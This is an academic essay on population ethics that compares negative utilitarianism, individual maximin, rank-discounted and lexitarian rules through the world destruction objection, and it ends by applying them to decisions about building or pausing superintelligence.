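The debate goes back to two notes in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) by the philosopher of science Karl Popper. He proposed replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering". He argued that human suffering gives us a direct reason to help, while we have no similar reason to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, and especially that one person's pleasure can outweigh another's pain.

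Popper meant this as a guide for governments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he wanted public policy to attack evils such as poverty, unemployment, war and disease, because people agree about these more easily than about new ways of being happy. He feared that a policy of maximising happiness would produce a benevolent dictatorship. He placed two other principles beside "Minimize suffering", tolerance of the tolerant and resistance to tyranny. He added that unavoidable suffering, such as hunger during a shortage, should fall on people as equally as possible.

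Sharing hunger equally does not reduce the total, which is the same whether one person bears 100 units or 100 people bear one unit each. If these people are otherwise equally well off, individual maximin favours spreading the hunger out. Popper's remarks therefore support individual maximin about as well as they support negative utilitarianism.

The encyclopedia credits Popper with the name "negative utilitarianism", but the name appears in neither passage. R. N. Smart used it in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page reply that made the objection famous. Suppose a ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. The people now alive are certain to suffer at least a little before they die naturally. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, so negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought we would certainly regard using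 it as wicked.

He drew similar conclusions about ordinary murder. Painless killing would benefit the victim, mourners would have reason to be glad, and the state could prevent chaos by licensing the killings. Even a somewhat painful killing might be justifiable, because most people will suffer more from future toothache and illness than they would from a quick stabbing.

Smart admitted that his example does not quite work against Popper, since destroying everyone might count as intolerant or tyrannical. But he thought Popper's extra principles needed their own justification. Opposing tyranny, for example, could be justified because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but that reason would not apply if the weapon killed everyone. If the principles conflicted, he thought anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would let it override the others.

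R. N. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, doubted in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) that Popper was a utilitarian. In a 1989 paper called *Negative utilitarianism*, the same title as his brother's, he wrote that charity should prevent us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense.

Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to a 1955 Swedish book by Ingemar Hedenius, published three years before the 1958 reply. Hedenius raised it against his own view that no good can counterbalance certain evils. Individual maximin implies something similar, because no amount of happiness for the other 999 people can make up for the one terrible life in A.

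### The objection step by step

We can set out Smart's argument in six steps:

1. One outcome is better than another if it contains less suffering.
2. Using the weapon would lead to less suffering than anything else the ruler could do.
3. So using the weapon would lead to the best available outcome.
4. People ought to do whatever leads to the best available outcome.
5. So the ruler ought to use the weapon.
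6. But using the weapon would be wicked, so at least one of the premises is false.

The argument first concludes that extinction would be better, then that someone ought to bring it about. The wickedness of using the weapon counts more strongly against the second conclusion than the first, because an act can be wrong even if its outcome is good. A doctor who kills one patient and gives her organs to five others does something terrible, although five survivors may be a better outcome than one. Someone could likewise say that the ruler would be wrong to use the weapon even if extinction would be better. They would keep the claim that less suffering is better and give up the claim that we ought always to produce the best outcome.

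Individual maximin only ranks outcomes, so it gives the ruler a duty only if we add that people ought to choose the highest-ranked outcome. Negative utilitarians cannot easily give this reply, because their view is usually a theory of right action. Knutsson defines it as the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would leave less suffering.

To test the ranking by itself, we need a case without killing. Suppose everyone now alive peacefully decides to have no children, and that their descendants would have lived in A. Anyone who thinks it would be worse if those thousand people never lived is objecting to the ranking. Knutsson similarly treats the world destruction objection as one about violence, and separates it from the complaint that negative utilitarians give suffering too much weight. He thinks phrases such as "even by violent means", from the philosopher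 Toby Ord, make the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic.

### What each rule ranks below extinction

The first two steps change when we apply the objection to individual maximin. The first step now ranks outcomes by their worst-off person, with E at zero. The second, the factual premise, must be that someone will have a life below neutral if humanity survives, not merely that someone will suffer.

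This makes a large difference because almost every good life contains some pain. Suppose each person in G has 30 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, for a lifetime welfare of +10. The table gives possible figures for the other worlds.

| World | Happiness and suffering in each life | Total suffering | Score under individual maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A | 999 people with 60 and 10, one with 0 and 100 | 10,090 | −100 |
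| G | 30 and 20 | 20,000 | +10 |
| B | 19 and 20 | 20,000 | −1 |
| H | 0 and 100 | 100,000 | −100 |

A negative utilitarian who gives happiness no weight ranks E first, then A, then G and B together, then H. Individual maximin ranks G first, then E, then B, then A and H together. Both views put extinction above A, B and H, but only the negative utilitarian puts it above G. On these figures the negative utilitarian even ranks A above G, because 999 people in A suffer less than anyone in G does. (A negative utilitarian who counted only the shortfall of lives below neutral would rank G and E equally.)

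One version of the objection, which Knutsson calls "Paradise with Suffering", applies only to negative utilitarianism. The world has become a paradise, but it would contain a little mild, brief suffering if it continued. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone instantly and painlessly to prevent that suffering. Individual maximin does not imply this as long as every life stays above neutral. If the suffering leaves even one life just below neutral, it ranks extinction higher, however many other people are in paradise.

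The two views also differ when someone can prevent bad lives without ending the world. If the sufferer in A were never born, the other 999 people would still be at +50, and individual maximin would rank that world far above E. The rule therefore favours extinction over A only when nobody can prevent the terrible life by other means. A negative utilitarian would still prefer extinction, because the 999 remaining lives would contain 9,990 units of suffering.

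Negative utilitarianism accounts better for the number of people rescued. Suppose H is about to happen, and someone could turn it into A by sparing 999 of the thousand people. Total suffering would fall by about 90%, but individual maximin gives no reason to do it, because one person would still be at −100. Leximin does give a reason. Plain maximin ranks ending the world above leaving one person in agony, yet ranks rescuing 999 others from the same agony no higher than leaving them in it. This combination is harder to defend than anything in the negative utilitarian's ranking, since both views draw their appeal from concern for people who suffer.

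Smart could also take for granted that some suffering lies ahead. If past lives count, individual maximin needs the much stronger assumption that someone in the future will, or at least might, have a worse life than anyone so far.

### Killing everyone in order to replace them

The replies reject different steps of the objection, so some remove the duty but leave the ranking in place. The table shows how each reply would affect individual maximin if it succeeded.

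| Reply | Duty to use the weapon | Ranking of extinction above A |
|---|---|---|
| Rival theories have similar implications | remains | remains |
| Real attempts would probably go wrong | disappears in practice | remains |
| People have rights against killing | disappears | remains |
| The rule applies only to institutions | disappears if basic liberties come first | disappears, with all other rankings of futures |
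| Autonomy counts as well as suffering | disappears | remains unless a victim falls below −100 |
| Extinction really would be better | remains unless we add rights | remains |
| Human existence has value apart from welfare | may disappear | may disappear |

Many critics who raise the objection favour traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Knutsson replies that they face a parallel objection. He quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who noted in 1984 that a utilitarian apparently cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people replace them. In one of Knutsson's own versions, someone can replace us with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines whose total welfare would be slightly greater. In another, the world is already a paradise without suffering, and its replacement would be slightly better. Traditional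 utilitarianism implies that killing everyone would be right in both cases.

A traditional utilitarian might answer that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations. Knutsson objects that nobody has explained how to count situations. In some situations, too, only the traditional utilitarian would kill everyone, because the replacements would suffer more than we do but have more than enough extra happiness to make up for it.

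Knutsson also thinks killing to prevent something bad is less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. He gives the examples of putting down a sick animal and of a police officer who shoots someone about to commit murder. The difference is real, but in these examples the one who dies is either the sufferer or the attacker. The ruler would kill billions of people who threaten nobody, and most of them want to live.

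Knutsson concludes that the objection gives us no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. He expects a similar result for *prioritarianism*, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. (Pettigrew's argument about risk-averse donors gives some support to this, since it reaches extinction from a traditional utilitarian's own values.)

Two cases test whether individual maximin can use the same defence. In both, everyone who has lived continues to count. In the first, 1,000 people have reached +5 and would finish at +10, and nobody would follow them. Their 1,000 replacements would each have +100. In the second, 1,000 people have reached +25 and would finish at +50, followed by 1,000 descendants at +10. Their 1,000 replacements would each have +20.

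| | Nobody intervenes | Everyone dies painlessly tonight | Everyone dies and others replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: lowest welfare | **10** | 5 | 5 |
| First case: total | 10,000 | 5,000 | **105,000** |
| Second case: lowest welfare | 10 | **25** | 20 |
| Second case: total | **60,000** | 25,000 | 45,000 |

In the first case, the traditional utilitarian favours killing and replacing everyone. Individual maximin favours leaving them alone, because an early death would make the victims the worst-off people in history. In the second case, the traditional utilitarian favours leaving everyone alone, but individual maximin favours killing them, even though every life in the table is worth living.

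Killing everyone and replacing nobody ranks even higher in the second case. Under plain maximin, if the dead continue to count, new people can lower the minimum but never raise it, so killing everyone without replacing them always ranks at least as high as killing and replacing them. If the dead do not count, replacement can rank highest. Suppose survival would lead to B, and killing everyone would lead to either G or E. With a critical level of zero, individual maximin then ranks killing everyone to bring about G above both alternatives.

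Individual maximin is therefore open to both objections. Knutsson's distinction between preventing bad lives and creating good ones doesn't help in the second case, because nobody there would have had a bad life. A traditional utilitarian still has to explain why replacing everyone would be acceptable before using the objection against maximin. But the comparison is no answer to a critic who thinks both theories are wrong about killing.

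### Whether destroying the world would work

Another reply is that nobody will ever have a weapon like the ruler's. Knutsson collects several reasons to doubt that killing everyone would minimise suffering. If humans died out, more wild animals might live and suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. Beings that suffer could evolve again on Earth, and other civilisations might spread through space and cause more suffering than we would. However, our extinction would prevent us from spreading suffering beyond Earth.

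The available methods of causing extinction are also poor. Knutsson thinks a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and that killing everyone with pathogens would be extremely difficult. He considers artificial intelligence one of the most feasible causes of human extinction, but an AI that expanded into space for resources might create vastly more sentient beings than it had killed. A negative utilitarian should worry about the total suffering of those beings, and a defender of individual maximin should worry about the worst life among them.

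These are good reasons for a real ruler not to try, but they don't affect the ranking of E above A. If someone invented a reliable weapon, the duty would return.

Some utilitarians add that we do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating, so a good person would become someone who could never kill everyone. Knutsson answers that killing everyone could still be the right act by the theory's own standard. If so, he argues, it would probably be best for at least someone, such as a president or dictator, to be prepared to do it.

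### Rights against killing

Perhaps the most natural reply is that the ruler would violate everyone's right to life. Such a right can act as a *side constraint*, which forbids certain acts even if they would lead to better outcomes. We can combine it with individual maximin by requiring people to choose the highest-ranked outcome they can reach without violating anyone's rights. The ruler then has a duty not to use the weapon.

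Smart's answer to Popper's extra principles is much weaker against this kind of right. He argued that tyranny is wrong because of the misery it eventually causes, so the reason against it disappears when nobody will be left to be miserable. But if killing people wrongs them in itself, the absence of survivors does not make it permissible.

Adding to utilitarianism avoids the world destruction objection only if the addition restricts what people may do. Knutsson describes a theory that adds the value of beauty and the virtue of courage. Someone who followed it might still have to destroy the world, and do so with courage, to make room for a more beautiful one.

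A right not to be killed also doesn't rule out letting humanity go extinct by other means. Suppose the ruler has no weapon, but an asteroid is about to kill everyone painlessly. She could deflect it without sacrificing anything, and humanity's future would then be A. If she did nothing, she would kill no one. So if extinction ranks above A and she ought to choose the best outcome that violates no one's rights, she ought to let the asteroid hit. To avoid this, we must also give people a right to be rescued, or deny that she has to choose the best permissible outcome. Neither change affects the ranking, so she would still have reason to hope that her attempt to deflect the asteroid failed.

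Voluntary childlessness raises the same problem without any killing. If everyone freely stopped having children, this would violate nobody's rights, and individual maximin would rank it above A. Rights against killing do not explain what would be wrong with that ranking.

### Limiting the rule to institutions

A defender could apply individual maximin only to institutions, as Rawls did with the difference principle. But limiting the rule to public policy does not remove the duty to use the weapon, because Smart's example is about a ruler, and a legislature could also vote to use it.

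Rawls's theory rules out the weapon because equal basic liberties come before any gain for the least advantaged. This priority serves as an institutional constraint on killing. Popper could say something similar, since he wanted legislation, rather than the benevolence of people in power, to safeguard his other principles.

If maximin is limited to designing institutions, it no longer ranks A against E. But it also no longer ranks any other whole futures, including G above H, so anyone who accepts this reply can no longer use maximin to compare futures.

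### Counting autonomy as well as suffering

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to keep negative utilitarianism by changing its account of what is bad. On his view, people have two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to run their own lives, and frustrating either is equally bad. Happiness still counts for nothing. To find out whether anyone has a duty to remove some condition, he asks five questions:

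1. Does it increase or prolong the frustration of someone's fundamental needs? If not, nobody has a duty.
2. Is that individual or group autonomous? If not, we skip the next question.
3. Do they accept the condition? If so, nobody has a duty.
4. Can they remove it without involving others? If so, others have no duty. If not, others have a provisional duty to help.
5. Would removing it frustrate the fundamental needs of others? If not, the provisional duty stands. If so, we must decide on further grounds, such as common sense and proportionality.

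Häyry applies this to humanity as a whole. Continued existence prolongs the frustration of human needs, but humanity can accept this, in which case nobody has a duty to end human existence. Someone with a "Big Red Button" that would make humankind disappear has no part in the decision. Häyry argues that people who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's.

Häyry's revision removes the duty to aim at extinction much more clearly than it removes the ranking. He denies that humankind has this moral duty, but he still says that it would be wise to aim at its own extinction and that a unanimous decision to die out would be rational.

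His answer also depends on treating humanity as one agent. Suppose we ask the five questions about the sufferer in A instead. She doesn't accept her condition and can't escape it alone, so others have a provisional duty to help. If they could help only by ending the world, that would frustrate the needs of the other 999 people, so the procedure would give no verdict and we would have to decide on further grounds. A defender of individual maximin will want to ask about her separately, because they don't think other people can accept her suffering on her behalf.

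Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, objects that an appeal to autonomy cannot rule out pressing the button. He holds that frustrating a preference matters only if it leaves some conscious being worse off. If a scientist annihilated the Earth in a millisecond, nobody would have time to notice and nobody would be left with a frustrated wish to live, so Akerma concludes that she would harm no one. He accepts the "grotesquely counterintuitive" result that murdering one person in a robbery is worse than instantly abolishing the human race, because the robbery affects the people who remain. He adds that he would not press the button himself, partly for fear that it might not work.

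Akerma's argument fails if people can lose something without being there to notice. Measuring welfare over whole lives allows for this, because even an unnoticed death can leave someone with a worse life than they would have had. Häyry can add that killing people against their will frustrates their need to run their own lives.

Even so, this addition helps individual maximin very little. Suppose everyone would die painlessly at +25, and that violating their autonomy lowers each person's score by 30. Extinction then scores −5, still well above A's −100. The violation changes the ranking only if it leaves someone below −100.

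### Accepting that extinction would be better

Finally, a defender can accept the conclusion. J. J. C. Smart doubted that negative utilitarianism would attract many people, but allowed that someone might like the principle enough to accept its consequences. Knutsson tries to make them easier to accept by arguing that most sentient beings fare terribly. He cites two experts who rated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but gave chickens raised for meat 3 and −8, which shows how uncertain such ratings are.

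Knutsson also denies that positive welfare exists. When he examines his own experiences, including what are usually considered the high points of life, he finds relief and the absence of discomfort but nothing above neutral. Other people say they have positive experiences, and he thinks the disagreement is partly about what to call those experiences. If he is right, extinction deprives nobody of anything good.

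Defenders of individual maximin should be wary of this argument, because it would remove the rule's main advantage over negative utilitarianism. If nothing is above neutral, nobody can have a life at +10, and G is impossible. Any suffering then puts a life below zero, so with a critical level of zero, E outranks every world in which anyone suffers.

A more modest defender can agree that good lives exist, accept that E is better than A, and add that rights forbid anyone to cause extinction. This position is consistent, and it is fairly plausible when the worst life is at −100, because many people think that the happiness of 999 others does not compensate someone in agony. It is much less plausible when the worst life is at −0.01, but individual maximin still ranks E above the inhabited world.

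People who think that A is better than E need a reply that changes the ranking. In a footnote, Smart mentions the possibility that conscious experience is so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he finds the metaphysics of this feeling odd. If existence has such a value, A could outrank E. But the people in H are conscious too, so we would have to decide how much suffering the value of consciousness can outweigh. The other way to rank A first is to let enough flourishing lives outweigh one terrible life, which requires a different formula.

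## Rankings that lie between the worst-off person and the total

Adding up welfare lets enough flourishing lives outweigh a terrible one, but it gives the worst-off person no priority. Someone drawn to individual maximin but unhappy with how it ranks extinction might want a rule that ranks G, where everyone is at +10, above A, and A above the empty world E. With a critical level of zero, individual maximin ranks both G and E above A, while the total ranks A above both.

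### Weights that shrink with rank

Asheim and Zuber propose *rank-discounted utilitarianism*, which counts everyone but gives more weight to people lower down. We line people up from the worst-off upwards and write $w_{[r]}$ for the lifetime welfare of the person at rank $r$. We then choose a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and give a population of $n$ people the score

$$W = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \beta^r\,(w_{[r]} - c),$$

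where $c$ is the critical level. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the worst-off person has a weight of 0.5, the next 0.25, the next 0.125, and so on. (The general version first passes welfare through an increasing function, but using welfare as it stands keeps the arithmetic simple.) The rule covers only inhabited worlds, but a sum with no terms is zero, so the natural score for E is 0.

With a critical level of zero, the sufferer in A contributes $-100\beta$. The weights of the other 999 people add up to almost exactly $\beta^2/(1-\beta)$, so A ranks above E when

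$$\frac{50\beta^2}{1-\beta} > 100\beta, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \beta > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the sufferer contributes −50 and everyone else together contributes 25, so A scores about −25 and ranks below E. Adding more people at +50 would never change this ranking, because the weights from the second rank upwards can't add up to more than 0.5, and the weights of the 999 people in A already add up to almost that much. If those 999 people were all at +101, however, A would rank just above E.

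| $\beta$ | A | G | B | H | Order, with E at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9.4 | 1.1 | −0.1 | −11.1 | G, E, B, A, H |
| 0.5 | −25 | 10 | −1 | −100 | G, E, B, A, H |
| 0.7 | 11.7 | 23.3 | −2.3 | −233 | G, A, E, B, H |
| 0.9 | 315 | 90 | −9 | −900 | A, G, E, B, H |
| 0.999 | 31,434 | 6,317 | −632 | −63,167 | A, G, E, B, H |

At $\beta = 0.7$ we get the order we were looking for, with G above A and A above E. This order holds only for $\beta$ between about 0.667, where A overtakes E, and about 0.733, where A overtakes G.

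The value of $\beta$ above which A ranks higher than E depends on how bad the worst life is. If the sufferer were at −0.01, A would rank higher for any $\beta$ above about 0.0002, so the ranking would avoid individual maximin's least plausible implication about extinction. If the sufferer were at −1,000, $\beta$ would have to exceed 0.95.

Asheim and Zuber prove that as $\beta$ approaches 0, rank discounting comes to rank any two populations as rank-by-rank leximin does. As $\beta$ approaches 1, it approaches the total. In between, it avoids some of the odd results at both ends. Plain maximin ranks G below a lone person at +11, but rank discounting does so only if $\beta$ is below 1/11. Ranking by total puts G below a large enough population at +0.1, but rank discounting does so only if $\beta$ is within about 0.00001 of 1.

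### One worst-off person against numerous better-off people

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden described two ways a rule can go to extremes. Maximin leads to the *tyranny of non-aggregation*, in which a small gain for the worst-off person justifies a sacrifice by any number of others. Ranking by the total leads to the *tyranny of aggregation*, in which tiny gains for enough well-off people justify a large sacrifice by the worst-off. For example, a gain of 0.01 each for 10,001 people outweighs a loss of 100 for someone in misery.

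Avoiding both looks easy. A rule avoids the first if, for some population size, it lets one person bear a sufficiently small loss when everyone else gains enough. To avoid the second, it only has to allow that, when a worst-off person is badly off and gains enough, there is some small loss that the best-off should accept, however many of them there are.

Asheim and Zuber nevertheless prove that a broad class of rules, those that add up welfare weighted by rank, cannot meet both conditions if they also satisfy *replication invariance*. This requires two equally good populations to remain equally good when we replace each person in both with the same number of copies. A person's weight can then depend only on their relative position, such as being in the bottom tenth. The proof considers two cases:

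1. The worst-off person takes all the weight in a population of any size. The rule is then maximin, and no gain for others can justify any loss for that person.
2. The better-off majority has some fixed share of the weight. As we replicate the population, the majority keeps its share, but the share of a single badly off person shrinks towards zero. In a large enough population, a trivial loss for each member of the majority outweighs a large gain for that person.

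(In the second case the very lowest position might keep a fixed share, so the proof gives the gain to a second person who starts out tied with the worst-off.)

They avoid the problem by giving up replication invariance and letting weights depend on absolute rank, as powers of $\beta$ do. The second worst-off person must have some weight, and each person's weight must be at least some fixed fraction of the combined weight of everyone above them. At $\beta = 0.9$, the combined weight of everyone above a given person is at most nine times that person's own weight. A gain of 10 for that person therefore outweighs a loss of 1 for everyone above them, however many there are, as long as nobody changes rank.

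Other weights would also work. Asheim and Zuber mention weights that fall in equal steps and reach zero after a chosen number of ranks. If only the six worst-off people count, with weights of 1, 5/6, 4/6 and so on, A scores 25 and ranks above E. If only five count, A ties with E. With any weights of this kind, nothing that happens to people above the last counted rank affects the ranking of outcomes.

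### What absolute ranks cost

Giving up replication invariance causes problems if we want to compare whole futures. At $\beta = 0.9$, A scores 315. Four copies of A together have four people at −100 and 3,996 at +50, and they score about −14, below E. Adding more people at +50 could never raise that score above zero. If we copied A until it had eight billion people, eight million of them would be at −100, and $\beta$ would have to exceed about 0.99999995 to keep that world above E. With $\beta$ that close to 1, the rule treats the original A and G almost exactly as the total does. So no single $\beta$ gives the order we wanted for both a village-sized and a planet-sized population.

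The ranking can also depend on people whom the choice cannot affect. Take $\beta = 0.7$, where A ranks above E, and suppose that one person lived long ago and had a neutral life, which adds nothing to any total. If humanity's future is A, this person comes second in the ranking, after the sufferer, and everyone else moves up a rank and loses weight. The history now scores about −13, while a history that ends with the neutral life scores 0, so extinction ranks higher again. Asheim and Zuber add that, for the same reason, we must also consider the population policies that people will adopt in the far future.

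Under the rule, the worst-off person's claim can also outweigh almost any competing claim if enough people are in the middle of the ranking. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9 and 100 unaffected people rank between the worst-off person and a top group of a million. A gain of 1 for the worst-off person then outweighs a loss of 1,000 for every member of the top group, provided they remain at the top. The rule meets the weak condition against non-aggregation but still allows what most critics of maximin would call tyranny. Adding a good life can also make a world worse. At $\beta = 0.5$, adding someone to a world with one person at +50 makes it worse unless the newcomer is at +25 or higher.

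To rank risky prospects, Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Probability Adjusted Rank-Discounted Utilitarianism*, put everyone who might exist into one ranking, where each person takes up a length equal to their probability of existing. If $\beta = 0.5$ and we again score E at 0, A for certain ranks below E, but a coin toss between A and E ranks above E. This happens because halving the sufferer's probability of existing reduces her share of the weight from 50% to about 29%, and the others get the rest. It is hard to see why a chance of something worse than extinction should be better than extinction.

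### Leaving some populations uncompared

Bossert and colleagues rank populations of the same size by total welfare. When the sizes differ, some people in one population have no counterpart in the other, so a small difference in total value may not be enough to rank one above the other. One population then ranks higher only if its lead reaches a threshold, which can depend on the difference in size. If neither leads by enough, the two remain unranked.

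With a critical level of zero, A leads E by 49,850, and their populations differ by 1,000 people. If the threshold is $t$ for each extra person, A ranks above E when $t$ is at most 49.85, and otherwise the two are uncompared. At $t = 20$, A ranks above E and H ranks below it, while G and B are uncompared with E. A world ranks above E at this threshold exactly when it ranks above E at every critical level from −20 to +20. G ranks above E at a critical level of zero but not at +20.

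The threshold could instead be the same for every difference in size. If it is always 20,000, G is uncompared with E, but two copies of G total 20,000 and rank above E. Large worlds can then rank above extinction even if everyone's life is only slightly good.

On either version, E never ranks above A, because A's total is positive. But neither version gives priority to the worst-off person. A ranks above G whatever the threshold, because the two populations are equally large. Lowering the sufferer from −100 to −10,000 would still leave A with a total of 39,950, enough to rank above E at $t = 20$. A threshold high enough to leave A and E uncompared would not rule out choosing extinction, and neither would leaving E unranked. This approach therefore suits people who already rank by totals and are unsure how to count additional lives, but it offers little to someone who started from concern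 for the person at −100.

### Suffering beyond compensation

Perhaps happiness can make up for ordinary suffering, but not for the very worst suffering. In *The weight of suffering*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) derives this view from premises that many people find plausible, though he does not endorse it. He starts with the claim that some number of lives in terrible agony is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. He adds that enough of these milder lives can outweigh any number of good lives.

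He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who are in both populations with the same welfare don't affect the comparison (*separability*).

Suppose one tortured life were at least as good as some number of mildly bad lives, say a thousand. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as two thousand mildly bad ones, and ten billion would be at least as good as ten trillion. That contradicts the first claim, that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of mildly bad ones. So a single tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad lives. By the second claim, for any group of good lives, enough mildly bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those mildly bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

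If −100 is at or below the level of a tortured life, E therefore ranks above A, and no number of flourishing people can change that. If the level is lower, such as −1,000, the principle does not rank A against E. It does improve on plain maximin in one respect, by ranking A far above H. The two have one sufferer in common, so by separability we only need to compare the other 999 lives, which are flourishing in A and in agony in H.

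Some philosophers think we can see the conclusion directly in Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", where a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen disagrees. He thinks readers object to what the citizens do to the child, and they can object to that even if the city's happiness is large enough to make up for her suffering. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, though helping her would destroy it. World A resembles this second case, since nothing about it implies that the 999 benefit from the sufferer's misery. Readers who reject A because of Omelas may not have the same objection to the second case.

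Mogensen considers the apparent support for extinction to be the view's greatest drawback. He offers two replies that might lessen the problem. First, a life might have to be so bad to count as tortured that we could doubt whether anyone will ever live one. Second, the view, like individual maximin, only ranks outcomes, so we may still have other reasons to preserve humanity.

Rejecting the premises also creates problems. If we deny that all populations are comparable, a weaker version of the argument still holds, with some large number of tortured lives in place of one. Even ten billion would be a tiny fraction of the roughly 10<sup>28</sup> future people that some estimates project. If we deny the first claim, the natural alternative is that enough mildly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony.

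Because rank discounting violates separability, it can satisfy both of Mogensen's claims about bad lives, with a critical level of zero, and still let sufficiently good lives make up for any one terrible life. But separability is also what makes the lives of ancient Egyptians irrelevant to our decisions. Without it, a neutral life from long ago can change how we should rank our options, as it did when it reversed the ranking of A and E.

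We could also deny the second claim and hold that some lives are so good that no number of mildly bad lives outweighs them. Mogensen describes a version of total utilitarianism that gives each life two numbers, one for what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. In its simplest form, we add up each kind separately and compare the second totals only if the first totals are tied. If the 999 people in A have enough of what is deeply important, their lives can outweigh the sufferer's.

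### Basic needs before everything else

*Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) develops a rule with the same structure for public policy. The *lexitarian* rule sorts people's needs into tiers, adds up how well a population meets the needs in the most basic tier, and moves to the next tier only to break a tie. Gains for some people can outweigh losses for others within a tier, but gains in a less basic tier cannot make up for losses in a more basic one, so no number of space trips makes up for one person going hungry.

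They think maximin goes too far in refusing trade-offs within the same kind of good. If the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day, maximin forbids reducing that to 390 grams, however much food millions of other people would gain. The lexitarian rule permits the reduction. To test whether education belongs in the same tier as food, they suggest asking whether depriving enough children of education could ever be worse than leaving one child hungry.

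The rule as Rusonik and colleagues state it never ranks E above A, because one of its axioms makes every population at least as good as no population. For the same reason, it never ranks E above H, where all 1,000 people have terrible lives. They call this a conservative choice, which spares a planner from deciding that certain lives are not worth living. In a comparison that includes extinction, however, the axiom assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is whether extinction could be better than a population of terrible lives.

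They note that a version without this axiom could give some lives negative value, though with several tiers they would have to change their definition of which needs are comparable. Whether A ranks above extinction (E) would then depend on how we score the good things in the other 999 lives, and two ways that both seem reasonable give opposite answers. Suppose the sufferer's −100 belongs entirely to the most basic tier. If meeting a person's basic needs counts as +1 in that tier, the other 999 people bring its total to 899, and A ranks above E. If meeting those needs counts as 0, and everything that makes the 999 lives good belongs to lower tiers, the total is −100 and E ranks above A.

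Lower tiers may also hardly ever matter, because two policies will almost never tie exactly on basic needs. Rusonik and colleagues answer that we can measure such needs only roughly, so a government may treat unnoticeable differences as ties. It could fund an opera, for example, if the expense made no noticeable difference to anyone's food or medicine. That reply works for small items in a budget, but A and E differ by a whole life of agony, which nobody could treat as unnoticeable.

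## Running both rules on building and pausing AI

People who make decisions about advanced AI choose between options such as building and pausing. Each option could lead to several worlds, so they can't pick A or E directly. Suppose both rules judge an option by its worst possible outcome and count the empty world E as zero. Individual maximin then becomes the minimum of minimums.

### Two decision tables

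Suppose that building *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, leads to G if the AI is safe and E if it is lethal. Pausing is certain to lead to A, in which 999 people flourish and one has a terrible life that a safe superintelligence would have prevented.

| Option | If the AI would be safe | If the AI would be lethal | Lowest worst-off person | Lowest total |
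|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | G | E | **0** | 0 |
| Pause | A | A | −100 | **49,850** |

Individual maximin favours building, because 0 is more than −100. Catastrophe maximin favours pausing, because 49,850 is more than 0.

This disagreement does not depend on caution about risk. Individual maximin ranks A below G, because the worst-off person in A is worse off than anyone in G, and it also ranks A below E. It would therefore favour building even if extinction were 99.9% likely. A has a higher total than G or E, so catastrophe maximin would favour pausing even if the AI were almost certainly safe. Averaging over the states instead of taking the minimum would change neither verdict.

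Now suppose building leads to A or E, while pausing leads to G or B. A successful AI might make nearly everyone's life excellent but leave one person to suffer horribly. A pause might give society time to adapt or bring a long stagnation in which every life is slightly worse than neutral.

| Option | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Lowest worst-off person | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
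| Build | A | E | −100 | **0** |
| Pause | G | B | **−1** | −1,000 |

This time individual maximin favours pausing and catastrophe maximin favours building. Oddly, individual maximin ranks building lower because of A, the world where the AI works, not because of the risk of extinction. Catastrophe maximin favours building despite that risk because B's total is below zero.

Here the minimum over states does matter. If building had a 95% chance of extinction and pausing had a 10% chance of B, the expected total would be about 2,500 for building and 8,900 for pausing, but catastrophe maximin would still favour building.

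Neither rule is inherently for or against pausing. The value of E affects only two of the four verdicts. Individual maximin favours building in the first table as long as E is above −100, and catastrophe maximin favours building in the second as long as E is above −1,000. For someone who values extinction below −1,000, catastrophe maximin therefore favours pausing in both tables.

### When H could follow either choice

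World H, where all 1,000 people have terrible lives, could plausibly follow either choice. The people who control a superintelligence might use it to oppress everyone else, and a pause might end in war or a lasting tyranny. If we add H as a possible outcome of every option in both tables, every option scores −100 under individual maximin and −100,000 under catastrophe maximin. The options in each table then tie under both rules, even if H has a one-in-ten chance under one option and a one-in-a-billion chance under the other.

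We could break the ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes:

| Option | Second-lowest worst-off person | Second-lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| Build: G, E or H | **0** | 0 |
| Pause: A or H | −100 | **49,850** |
| Build: A, E or H | −100 | **0** |
| Pause: G, B or H | **−1** | −1,000 |

This restores the original verdicts, but only if H is exactly as bad under both options. If H would contain 1,001 people after building and 1,000 after pausing, catastrophe maximin favours pausing because one fewer person would suffer. The choice then depends entirely on which version of H is slightly worse, and nobody could judge that with any confidence.

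### What has to go into the tables

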